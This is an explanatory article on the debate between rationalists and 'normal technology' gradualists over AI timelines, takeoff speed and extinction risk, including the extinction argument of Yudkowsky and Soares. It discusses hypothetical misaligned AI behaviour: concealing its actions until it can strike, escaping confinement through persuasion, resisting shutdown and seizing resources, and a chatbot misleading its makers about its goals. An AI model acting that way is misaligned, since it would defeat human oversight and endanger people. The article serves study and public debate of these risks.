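# Short AI timelines and high extinction risk: the rationalist case and the gradualist reply

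## What the two sides disagree about

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Members of the community that grew up around the two sites are called rationalists. They try to reason explicitly with probabilities and to allow for the known biases of human judgement. Many of them believe that AI will surpass people at almost all mental work within years, and that it could well kill everyone. The community overlaps with the field of AI safety and with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

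Their best-known opponents are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, when both were at Princeton University. They class AI with electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson explained in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Such technologies change society greatly, but over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly. "Gradualist" is a convenient name for anyone who expects AI to follow this pattern, however fast the technology itself advances, though not everyone who fits the name uses it. The word "normal" has misled some readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

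### Four separate questions

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the outlook common among rationalists into three claims. AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI; that process will quickly produce systems far beyond the ablest humans; and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim, he points out, joins a view about where AI is heading to a view about speed and scale, so a person can accept the direction and doubt the schedule. None of the three mentions extinction. With that added, the dispute comes down to four questions:

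- When will AI match human experts?
- How fast will it improve after that?
- How fast will society change as a result?
- How likely is AI to kill everyone?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but definitions vary so much that by early 2026 some writers thought existing models already qualified. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses a stricter term, "strong AGI", for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

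The rationalist side of that statement came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. It prefers narrower milestones to "AGI". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the first of these, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the other two:

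- An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Two measurements come up often in arguments about how close these are. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a company's work. Whose work is sped up matters, because engineers who write code twice as fast do not double the pace of AI progress. Research is also limited by the time experiments take and the chips available to run them.

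The two sides disagree about how quickly AI would improve after reaching roughly human level. Takeoff is the transition from that level to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. If this feedback is strong enough, the result is an "intelligence explosion".

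One can believe that AI will speed up AI research and still doubt that superintelligence will follow. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that proof of faster AI research is not proof of superintelligence, because the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field may depend on data from outside AI research. In a 2026 post, Narayanan distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task, and automating the whole process, and argues that none of these amounts to faster progress, let alone an explosion.

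**Change in society.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, including the changes in work and institutions that make it useful. Even if an AI could design a good drug in an afternoon, patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody also changed how trials work.

**Extinction.** A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In the Asterisk statement, both groups agreed that alignment, the problem of training AI to act on human values and expectations, remains unsolved. Kapoor and Narayanan think other ways of controlling AI will help manage the danger. The AI Futures authors agree for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

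The four questions are not fully independent. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, so slow diffusion would also slow the growth of its abilities. They concede that the normal-technology view would have failed if strong AGI arrived and went into use within a decade. Both sides agree that AI behaves like a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They disagree about whether it is coming soon and by what route.

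### The answers come in different combinations

A short timeline, a fast takeoff and a high p(doom) are separate claims, though people often treat them as a set. Kokotajlo holds all three. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted him and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10–20% and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a serious plan in either case.

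In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on large clusters of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in kind. Patel spent a year and a half arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

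The leading gradualists now say they expect fast invention and slow diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) predict that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They say many AI chief executives, who predict a century of progress in a few years, believe instead that superintelligence will overcome the limits that people and organisations impose. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics believe this too. So an executive who promises cures for most diseases and an activist who predicts extinction may agree about arrival, takeoff and diffusion, and disagree only about whether the outcome is good. The combination of short timelines and optimism is also old. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for more than two decades, and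 he writes about it mostly as good news.

The word "gradual" adds to the confusion because people use it in three ways. Some use it to describe takeoff. A researcher who expects a gradual takeoff may mean that AI will need ten years to get from human level to superintelligence, and may also expect each new system to upend the economy as soon as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to describe diffusion, the spread of AI through hospitals, courts and firms. Others use it to mean "without sudden jumps". The AI Futures Project expects progress to be gradual in this last sense but still very rapid, with many steps close together.

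### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. Most people quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks this is 50% likely to have happened. The median is easy to confuse with the single most likely year. It can be much later, because progress could be delayed for decades but AI can't arrive earlier than now. Neither figure shows how unsure the forecaster is. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a chance of more than 10% that it would come after 2050.

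*AI 2027* described a plausible early case, but because of this confusion much of the public took the title as a prediction. When the scenario came out, three of its authors had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI, according to the Asterisk statement.

Forecasters also differ in which milestone they are predicting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of the things people mean when they ask how long is left: the time until an AI with some ability exists, until it affects the physical world, until humans drop out of AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. These events could be years apart, so two forecasts that look incompatible may concern different events. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement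 by 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their date for strong AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. The two forecasts are compatible if AI takes some years to get from improving itself to doing everything else.

Last, many forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a treaty that halted development would not prove them wrong. A forecaster who thought a slowdown likely would give later dates in an unconditional forecast. Risk figures also depend on their conditions and time spans. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 10% over the next year. He also put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive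 steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). These figures are compatible because they differ in both time span and condition. Both are for takeover, which people might survive.

### Same number, different reasons

Even when two people mean the same outcome over the same period, a single p(doom) hides the reasoning behind it. Take two invented people, Anna and Ben, and suppose that only superintelligence could cause extinction. Anna gives 50% to superintelligence by 2035 and 40% to extinction if it comes. Ben gives 90% and 22%. To get the risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2035, each multiplies the two numbers:

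- Anna: 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20
- Ben: 0.90 × 0.22 = 0.198

Both would say "about 20%", and a survey would record them as agreeing. Now give them some news.

| News | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| Superintelligence by 2035 becomes certain | 40% | 22% |
| AI progress stalls, and each takes 30 points off the chance of superintelligence by 2035 | 8% | 13% |
| AI proves harder to control, and each adds 20 points to the chance of extinction if it comes | 30% | 38% |

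A run of startling advances should frighten Anna but barely affect Ben, who already expected them. Evidence that AI is hard to control should worry Ben more than Anna, because he is nearly sure that superintelligence is coming. To find out where they differ, they have to compare their estimates of how likely superintelligence is and how likely humans are to lose control of it, rather than their overall p(doom).

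The cut-off date also affects the estimate. If Anna gives an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2100, with the same 40% risk whenever it comes, her figure for the century is 32%, and she can honestly quote either that or her earlier figure.

### Where the camps stood in November 2026

On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within a week Lifland and colleagues were forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Not all rationalists agreed. Mowshowitz, a prominent writer among them, still put the probability of that outcome somewhat below 50% and worried that others were overreacting. By then Kapoor and colleagues were taking recursive self-improvement seriously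 enough to set up a research organisation that would, among other things, measure progress towards it, but they still expected institutions to determine how fast life changes.

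## How the rationalist community came to expect dangerous AI soon

People in the rationalist community believed that AI could destroy humanity long before they believed that such AI was coming soon. Until about 2020, the community's leading writers mostly argued that superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came, and declined to name a date.

### Good and Vinge

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the century ended. He was hopeful, and wrote that human survival depended on building it early. His one proviso was that the machine be "docile enough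 to tell us how to keep it under control".

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought Good had left out the disturbing part. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he considered human extinction a possible result. He doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined, because if it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have years, by its own clock, to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He doubted that laws would help either, because the military and economic advantages were so large that a ban would only ensure someone else built it first.

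Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he described thought computers would match the raw computing power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the time already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power, and another thought they might have only a ten-billionth.

### From building superintelligence to fearing it

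Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, argued about these ideas on email lists in the 1990s. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all posted on the best known list, Extropians. Yudkowsky, then young, wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build it. He assumed that a mind much smarter than ours would also see more clearly what was right and act on it.

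Over the next few years he gave that up. He decided that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does nothing to make those goals good. The Singularity Institute later described its job as working out how to make the intelligence explosion turn out well. It saw the danger in an AI's indifference rather than malice, since an AI might put scarce resources that people need to other uses. It also said that it didn't know when the explosion would come, because AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insights. Extrapolating a trend can't predict when such insights will come.

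Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts known as the Sequences. Most deal with probability, bias and evolution rather than AI, and they taught a generation of readers to treat beliefs as probabilities. A 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), gives an example. You have evidence that makes it 80% likely that a fair coin landed heads, or odds of 4 to 1. You tell a perfect reasoner who trusts you, and she replies that she now puts heads at 25%, or 1 to 3. She must have separate evidence favouring tails by 12 to 1, so you should adopt her figure. Someone used to reasoning this way finds it natural to state a p(doom) and faintly evasive to refuse.

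The same training teaches people to take small probabilities seriously. An expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives counts as 80 million expected deaths. Hanson put the chance of the disaster Yudkowsky feared at less than 1%, yet he agreed that some people should already be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly.

### Could one AI outgrow the world economy?

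In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about "foom", a sudden leap in an AI's power. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but that progress so far did not strongly suggest it would arrive in the next few decades. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky put the probability of that at more than 10%.

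Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. He argued that since nobody would believe this business plan, we should not believe the same story about an AI. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers, and he spent years pursuing the idea with a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

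Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team improves a tool by 50% and that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could speed up typing and editing, but he couldn't improve the brain processes that produce good ideas. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the processes it uses to find further improvements.

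The difference is roughly like that between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. If you spend the interest each year, your total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If you reinvest it, growth depends on what you already have, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. On this view, human science had always relied on the same brains, so its past growth was a poor guide to a process that improved the brains themselves. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate an AI's growth rate this way, but he predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because only a narrow range of feedback strengths would produce growth that looked gradual to a human observer. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, stalled when it eventually ran out of useful revisions.

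His main evidence that the loop would be strong came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its basic layout is close to a chimpanzee's, yet humans can build nuclear reactors. Natural selection acted on brains with roughly steady pressure and did not seem to meet sharply diminishing returns before humans evolved.

Hanson thought you could "prove" almost anything with a model in which two quantities speed each other up, if you left out everything that slows them down. The economy is already full of such loops. More people have more ideas, and cheaper transport allows larger factories, yet the combined result is usually steady exponential growth. He counted three great accelerations in the human past, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He compared a mind to New York City, which would be more valuable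 than a perfectly planned empty city despite its badly placed roads, because most of its value lies in its contents. He also pointed out that those who start a revolution have gained less from it each time, as knowledge spreads to others faster. Invading farmers supplied perhaps 20–50% of the later population in the places they reached. Western Europe increased its share of the world's descendants by less than a factor of 2.5 by industrialising first.

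Part of the argument was about what speed counted as fast. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean growth of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might take years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

Their disagreement rested on a dispute about method that has never been settled. Hanson wanted to use theories that many researchers had tested on familiar cases, above all the economics of growth. Yudkowsky objected that all of those theories assume researchers with human brains, so none can be used to predict what happens when the brains change. He thought that predicting something wholly new requires reasoning from causes to loose, qualitative conclusions. Most of the later case for an intelligence explosion depends on this preference for causal argument over precedent. Hanson made the good reply that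 a theory built on a handful of events, most of them prehistoric, is very easy to fit and very hard to prove wrong. But as Yudkowsky noticed, Hanson's own model of machine intelligence also applied growth theory well beyond the cases on which it had been tested.

Hanson expected the first machine minds to be scanned human brains running on computers, and he thought their arrival could speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky mockingly paraphrased this as the economy doubling every month. Hanson denied only that one project would leave everybody else behind, so he was not a gradualist in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor are.

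Hanson and Yudkowsky both guessed wrong about how AI would be developed. Today's AI came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not from brain scans or a few deep insights. This fits Hanson's view that content matters most only in part, because his example of content was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people typed in by hand. Yudkowsky had asked whether there might be some trick for learning content much faster, and training neural networks on text turned out to be one.

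### Bostrom leaves the date open

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. He wrote that the argument did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, and he said only that superintelligence was somewhat likely this century. The urgency came from his claim that humanity would get only one chance, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. His terms for takeoff speed referred to shorter periods than they do today. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, he called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days and moderate if it lasted months or years.

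The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

### Would takeoff be continuous?

In 2018 Paul Christiano revived Hanson's side of the argument in a post called "Takeoff Speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would need about 19% a year for the four-year doubling, far faster than the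 world economy has ever grown, and a one-year doubling needs 100%.

Christiano thought AI takeoff would more likely be gradual, though he gave a sudden one about a one-in-three chance. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredible machine, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will still have huge effects. Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception he could find. If he was right, the world would change a great deal before superintelligence arrived, so researchers would have slightly-below-human AIs to experiment on and governments would have time to notice. In a sudden takeoff, all the safety work would have to be ready beforehand.

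Yudkowsky went through the post line by line, and the exchange appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly expected that the economy would grow at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought growth figures would give no warning, partly because regulators hold back useful inventions. He was close to Narayanan and Kapoor in accepting that inventions spread slowly, but he thought an AI able to destroy the world would not seek regulators' permission. He also expected a dangerous AI to hide, because it would have every reason to lie low while it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, and a reason to strike once it could conceal everything.

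Yudkowsky and Christiano also returned to the example of chimpanzees. Chimps have nearly all of our brain design but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect an AI with 95% of the ingredients to have even 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimps for doing science, so small changes that evolution didn't favor could have made them much better at it. AI companies, he argued, do look for usefulness and will make easy improvements as they appear. Alexander compared evolution to a company that had forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but companies seldom forget to do so. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small design change can produce many abilities at once.

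Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the order, but he thought the gap might be a month or an hour. He pointed to nuclear chain reactions, which die out if each splitting atom splits 0.999 others on average but grow without limit if it splits 1.001. Alexander sided mostly with Christiano in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that early coding assistants had probably made AI research a little easier without setting off runaway improvement, and that laboratories get plenty of work from interns who couldn't run a laboratory. Progress since then has looked more like this gradual pattern. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026. Christiano's account requires an intermediate stage of this kind, while Yudkowsky's allows it to be very short.

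History mostly fits Christiano's pattern too. AI Impacts looked for periods in which world output doubled without having first doubled over a span four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This gives the pattern some support, but estimates of world output in 4000 BC are weak evidence.

A harder problem for Christiano was deciding what should be gradual. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, continued a smooth trend in how well such models predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the trend had not enabled anyone to predict which abilities would appear, or when. Christiano offered to forecast any measure Yudkowsky cared about. Yudkowsky found it difficult to choose one, because both men expected steady progress until the point when Yudkowsky thought everyone would die.

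Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet, as the Sequences recommend. They record that Yudkowsky posted one new result as an "iota of evidence" for his opponent, and two weeks later another that he thought might refute him. They settled on a bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one "bit" of evidence. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result did not yet meet the bet's terms but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. A factor of two on a maths contest is also very weak evidence about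 whether takeoff will be continuous, and Alexander admitted that he hadn't traced how the two were connected.

Readers still moved towards Yudkowsky. In an informal survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). A summary of the exchanges, *MIRI Conversations*, calls the two camps "gradualists" and "catastrophists". So the community had its own gradualists, first Hanson and then Christiano, well before the word became useful for its critics. They used "gradual" to mean that the world would get very strange over a few years instead of overnight.

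### Biological anchors

None of this gave a date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate one in a 2020 draft report, which she discusses at length in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She asked when "transformative" AI would become affordable. By this she meant software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her method has four steps.

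She first estimated how much computing the brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she assumed that a transformative AI would need to run at roughly that rate.

**2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI.** Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons, or anchors, which Epoch AI sets out:

- *Lifetime:* training takes as much computing as a brain does while growing up, from birth to age 32. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴ operations.
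- *Evolution:* training takes as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations.
- *Genome:* the AI needs as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.
- *Three neural-network anchors:* the AI is a network about as powerful as a brain, and known trends show how many training examples a network of that size needs.

For the neural-network anchors, the cost of training is

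operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether a change to the AI made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it may be about a second. For running a company, it could be a year, which multiplies the computation needed for training by about 30 million. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons because she didn't know which would apply.

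Ajeya Cotra then assigned a probability to each of her six anchors. The three neural-network anchors got 65% between them, including 30% for the medium horizon, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. All six together got 90%, and she kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

**4. When the computing becomes affordable**

She projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the largest sum anyone would spend. She then took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that the computing it needs would cost no more than that sum. Her median was around 2050.

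In the last step, the forecast date depends heavily on the choice of anchor. If affordable computing grows tenfold every five years, two anchors that differ by a factor of a million give dates 30 years apart. The lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. The report was still influential. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called it the most informative forecast he knew. He estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060.

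Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. He argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that counting a brain's operations tells you almost nothing about how many a computer needs. The computing an AI needs depends on its design, and nobody had yet discovered the design that would matter. A challenge he set appears in *Bio Anchors*, a fan wiki's page on Alexander's post about the report. It concerns Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the computing a task requires every two or three years. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. On that assumption, researchers in 2006, three or four halvings earlier, should have been able to match it with 8 to 16 times as much computing. But they had barely learned to train deep networks by then, and he doubted that such a modest increase would have been enough. He thought new ideas let researchers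 do things they couldn't do before, which a smooth efficiency curve hides.

This is a strong criticism of the method, but it doesn't favour any particular date. If the date depends on unknown ideas, a confident forecast of 2030 has no better foundation than one of 2050. Yudkowsky believed the error made Cotra's dates too late, and two years later she moved her forecast earlier, though for other reasons.

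In August 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI, because an AI that could automate AI research would be enough to bring about the other advances. Models trained on short tasks were more broadly capable than she had expected, which made the short-horizon anchor, which assumes less training compute, more plausible. She also now expected early AI products to attract money and speed up research. And two more years of building bigger models had produced no major sign that the approach was failing.

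### Shorter timelines and a darker mood

GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, and it could do many things that nobody had trained it to do. Earlier in 2020, OpenAI researchers had published "scaling laws", which showed that language models' errors fall predictably as developers add data, computing and parameters. This greatly changed the outlook for people who had thought the arrival of dangerous AI depended on unforeseeable insights, because if money could buy progress, they could extrapolate it.

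Kokotajlo and Lifland later reconstructed their own median dates for AGI from old posts and forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | not known |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not known |
| November 2020 | 2030 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | not recorded | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | not recorded |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |

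The rows are not strictly comparable. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast, for example, was for the "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, his median moved by about twenty years in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. Lifland took longer to accept short timelines because he suspected that AI safety attracted people who already had them. He moved toward them in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

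Short timelines also make Christiano's position harder to hold. Kokotajlo noted that if human-level AI arrives in 2030 and takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, the world economy should already be doubling in 2029. Anyone who found that absurd had to accept either a later date or a more sudden takeoff. Kokotajlo gave the more sudden takeoff a 70% probability.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic before the scaling results, but after them he stopped softening his view. In September 2021 he said that a world which reacted sensibly to warning signs would be dying "with unrealistic amounts of dignity". He developed the phrase into a post, "Death with Dignity", on April Fools' Day 2022. He thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero and proposed that people work to raise it anyway. Anyone who doubled that chance, however small it was, would earn humanity one bit of dignity, the unit in which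 he and Christiano had just framed their bet. In June he published "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty reasons to expect failure, and he later expanded the case into a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Christiano replied to the list within weeks. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently taking control away from humanity, but he thought Yudkowsky was much too sure, in part because researchers would get to study weaker systems first. Pessimism spread anyway. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the organiser of the rationalists' winter gathering in Berkeley told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think they would make it. Timelines never converged to the same degree. When Kokotajlo's group began drafting what became *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median forecast and Lifland's were still eleven years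 apart.

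## The case that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sets out the extinction argument for the general public. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die, but they don't say when this will happen. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they think somebody will eventually build one because companies are trying to, AI can speed up the research, and nothing in physics prevents machines from matching brains.

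### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers grow AIs instead of designing them.
2. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humanity would not get a second try.

To make a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. A fairly simple procedure then adjusts those numbers for months while the model processes trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, but nobody can tell what it will do by inspecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea what its DNA will do. Few people in the field dispute this account. If engineers can't find a model's goal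 in its weights, they can't check that the goal is the one they intended.

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI will "want" things, they mean that it will behave as though it wants them, whatever happens inside it. The chess program Stockfish, for example, behaves as though it wants to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps. They think that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks will produce this kind of behavior, and companies are also building goal-directed agents on purpose because people will pay for them.

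Their main reason for expecting AI to have the wrong goals is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only leaving descendants, but it produced a jumble of drives such as hunger, lust and the desire for status. Those drives led our ancestors to reproduce well enough, but people with the same drives now use contraception, join monasteries and eat ice cream. Nobody who knew only what evolution was selecting for could have predicted this.

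Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) retells the book's story of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. If the training worked exactly as specified, a superintelligent Mink would put people in cages and make them chat delightedly all day. With a small complication, it would prefer artificial chat partners and have no use for people. With another, it would find that strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector better than any conversation. While Mink is still weak, it tells the company that it only wants nice chats. It might be sincere, just as someone who had never heard of opioids could honestly say she didn't want heroin.

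The third premise explains why a strange goal would be dangerous. Suppose an AI wants only to prove theorems. More computers would let it prove more theorems, so it has a reason to get more computers. If people switch it off, it will prove none, so it has a reason to stop them. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The AI would have a reason to act against people even if it didn't hate them, because they would be using land and energy that it could use, and they might switch it off or build a rival. The argument does require a large or open-ended goal. An AI that wanted to finish this afternoon's spreadsheet and cared about nothing afterwards would have little reason to seize the world's resources.

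Yudkowsky and Soares consider five reasons an AI might spare us, listed in *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025). We might be useful to it, trade with it, or make good pets. It might have a use for some altered kind of human, or it might not care enough to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares answer each one, and their general reply is that a world of flourishing people is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve an alien purpose.

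Proponents of this case expect humanity to fare against a superintelligence as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would against a modern army. The cavalry would lose partly because it couldn't imagine what it was facing. An AI might also think thousands of times faster than we do, because the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. It could copy itself in minutes.

The last premise is that people can't learn to make superintelligence safe by trial and error, which is how engineers usually get difficult things right. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it. They compare the problem to three fields where mistakes are hard to catch or correct: space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where an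 intelligent opponent looks for the one case the defenders forgot.

### How the premises combine

The conclusion needs all five premises, so near-certainty is difficult to reach. If the premises were independent, someone who gave each one 80% would arrive at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, the result would be about 77%. Reaching 99% would require being about 99.8% sure of every premise.

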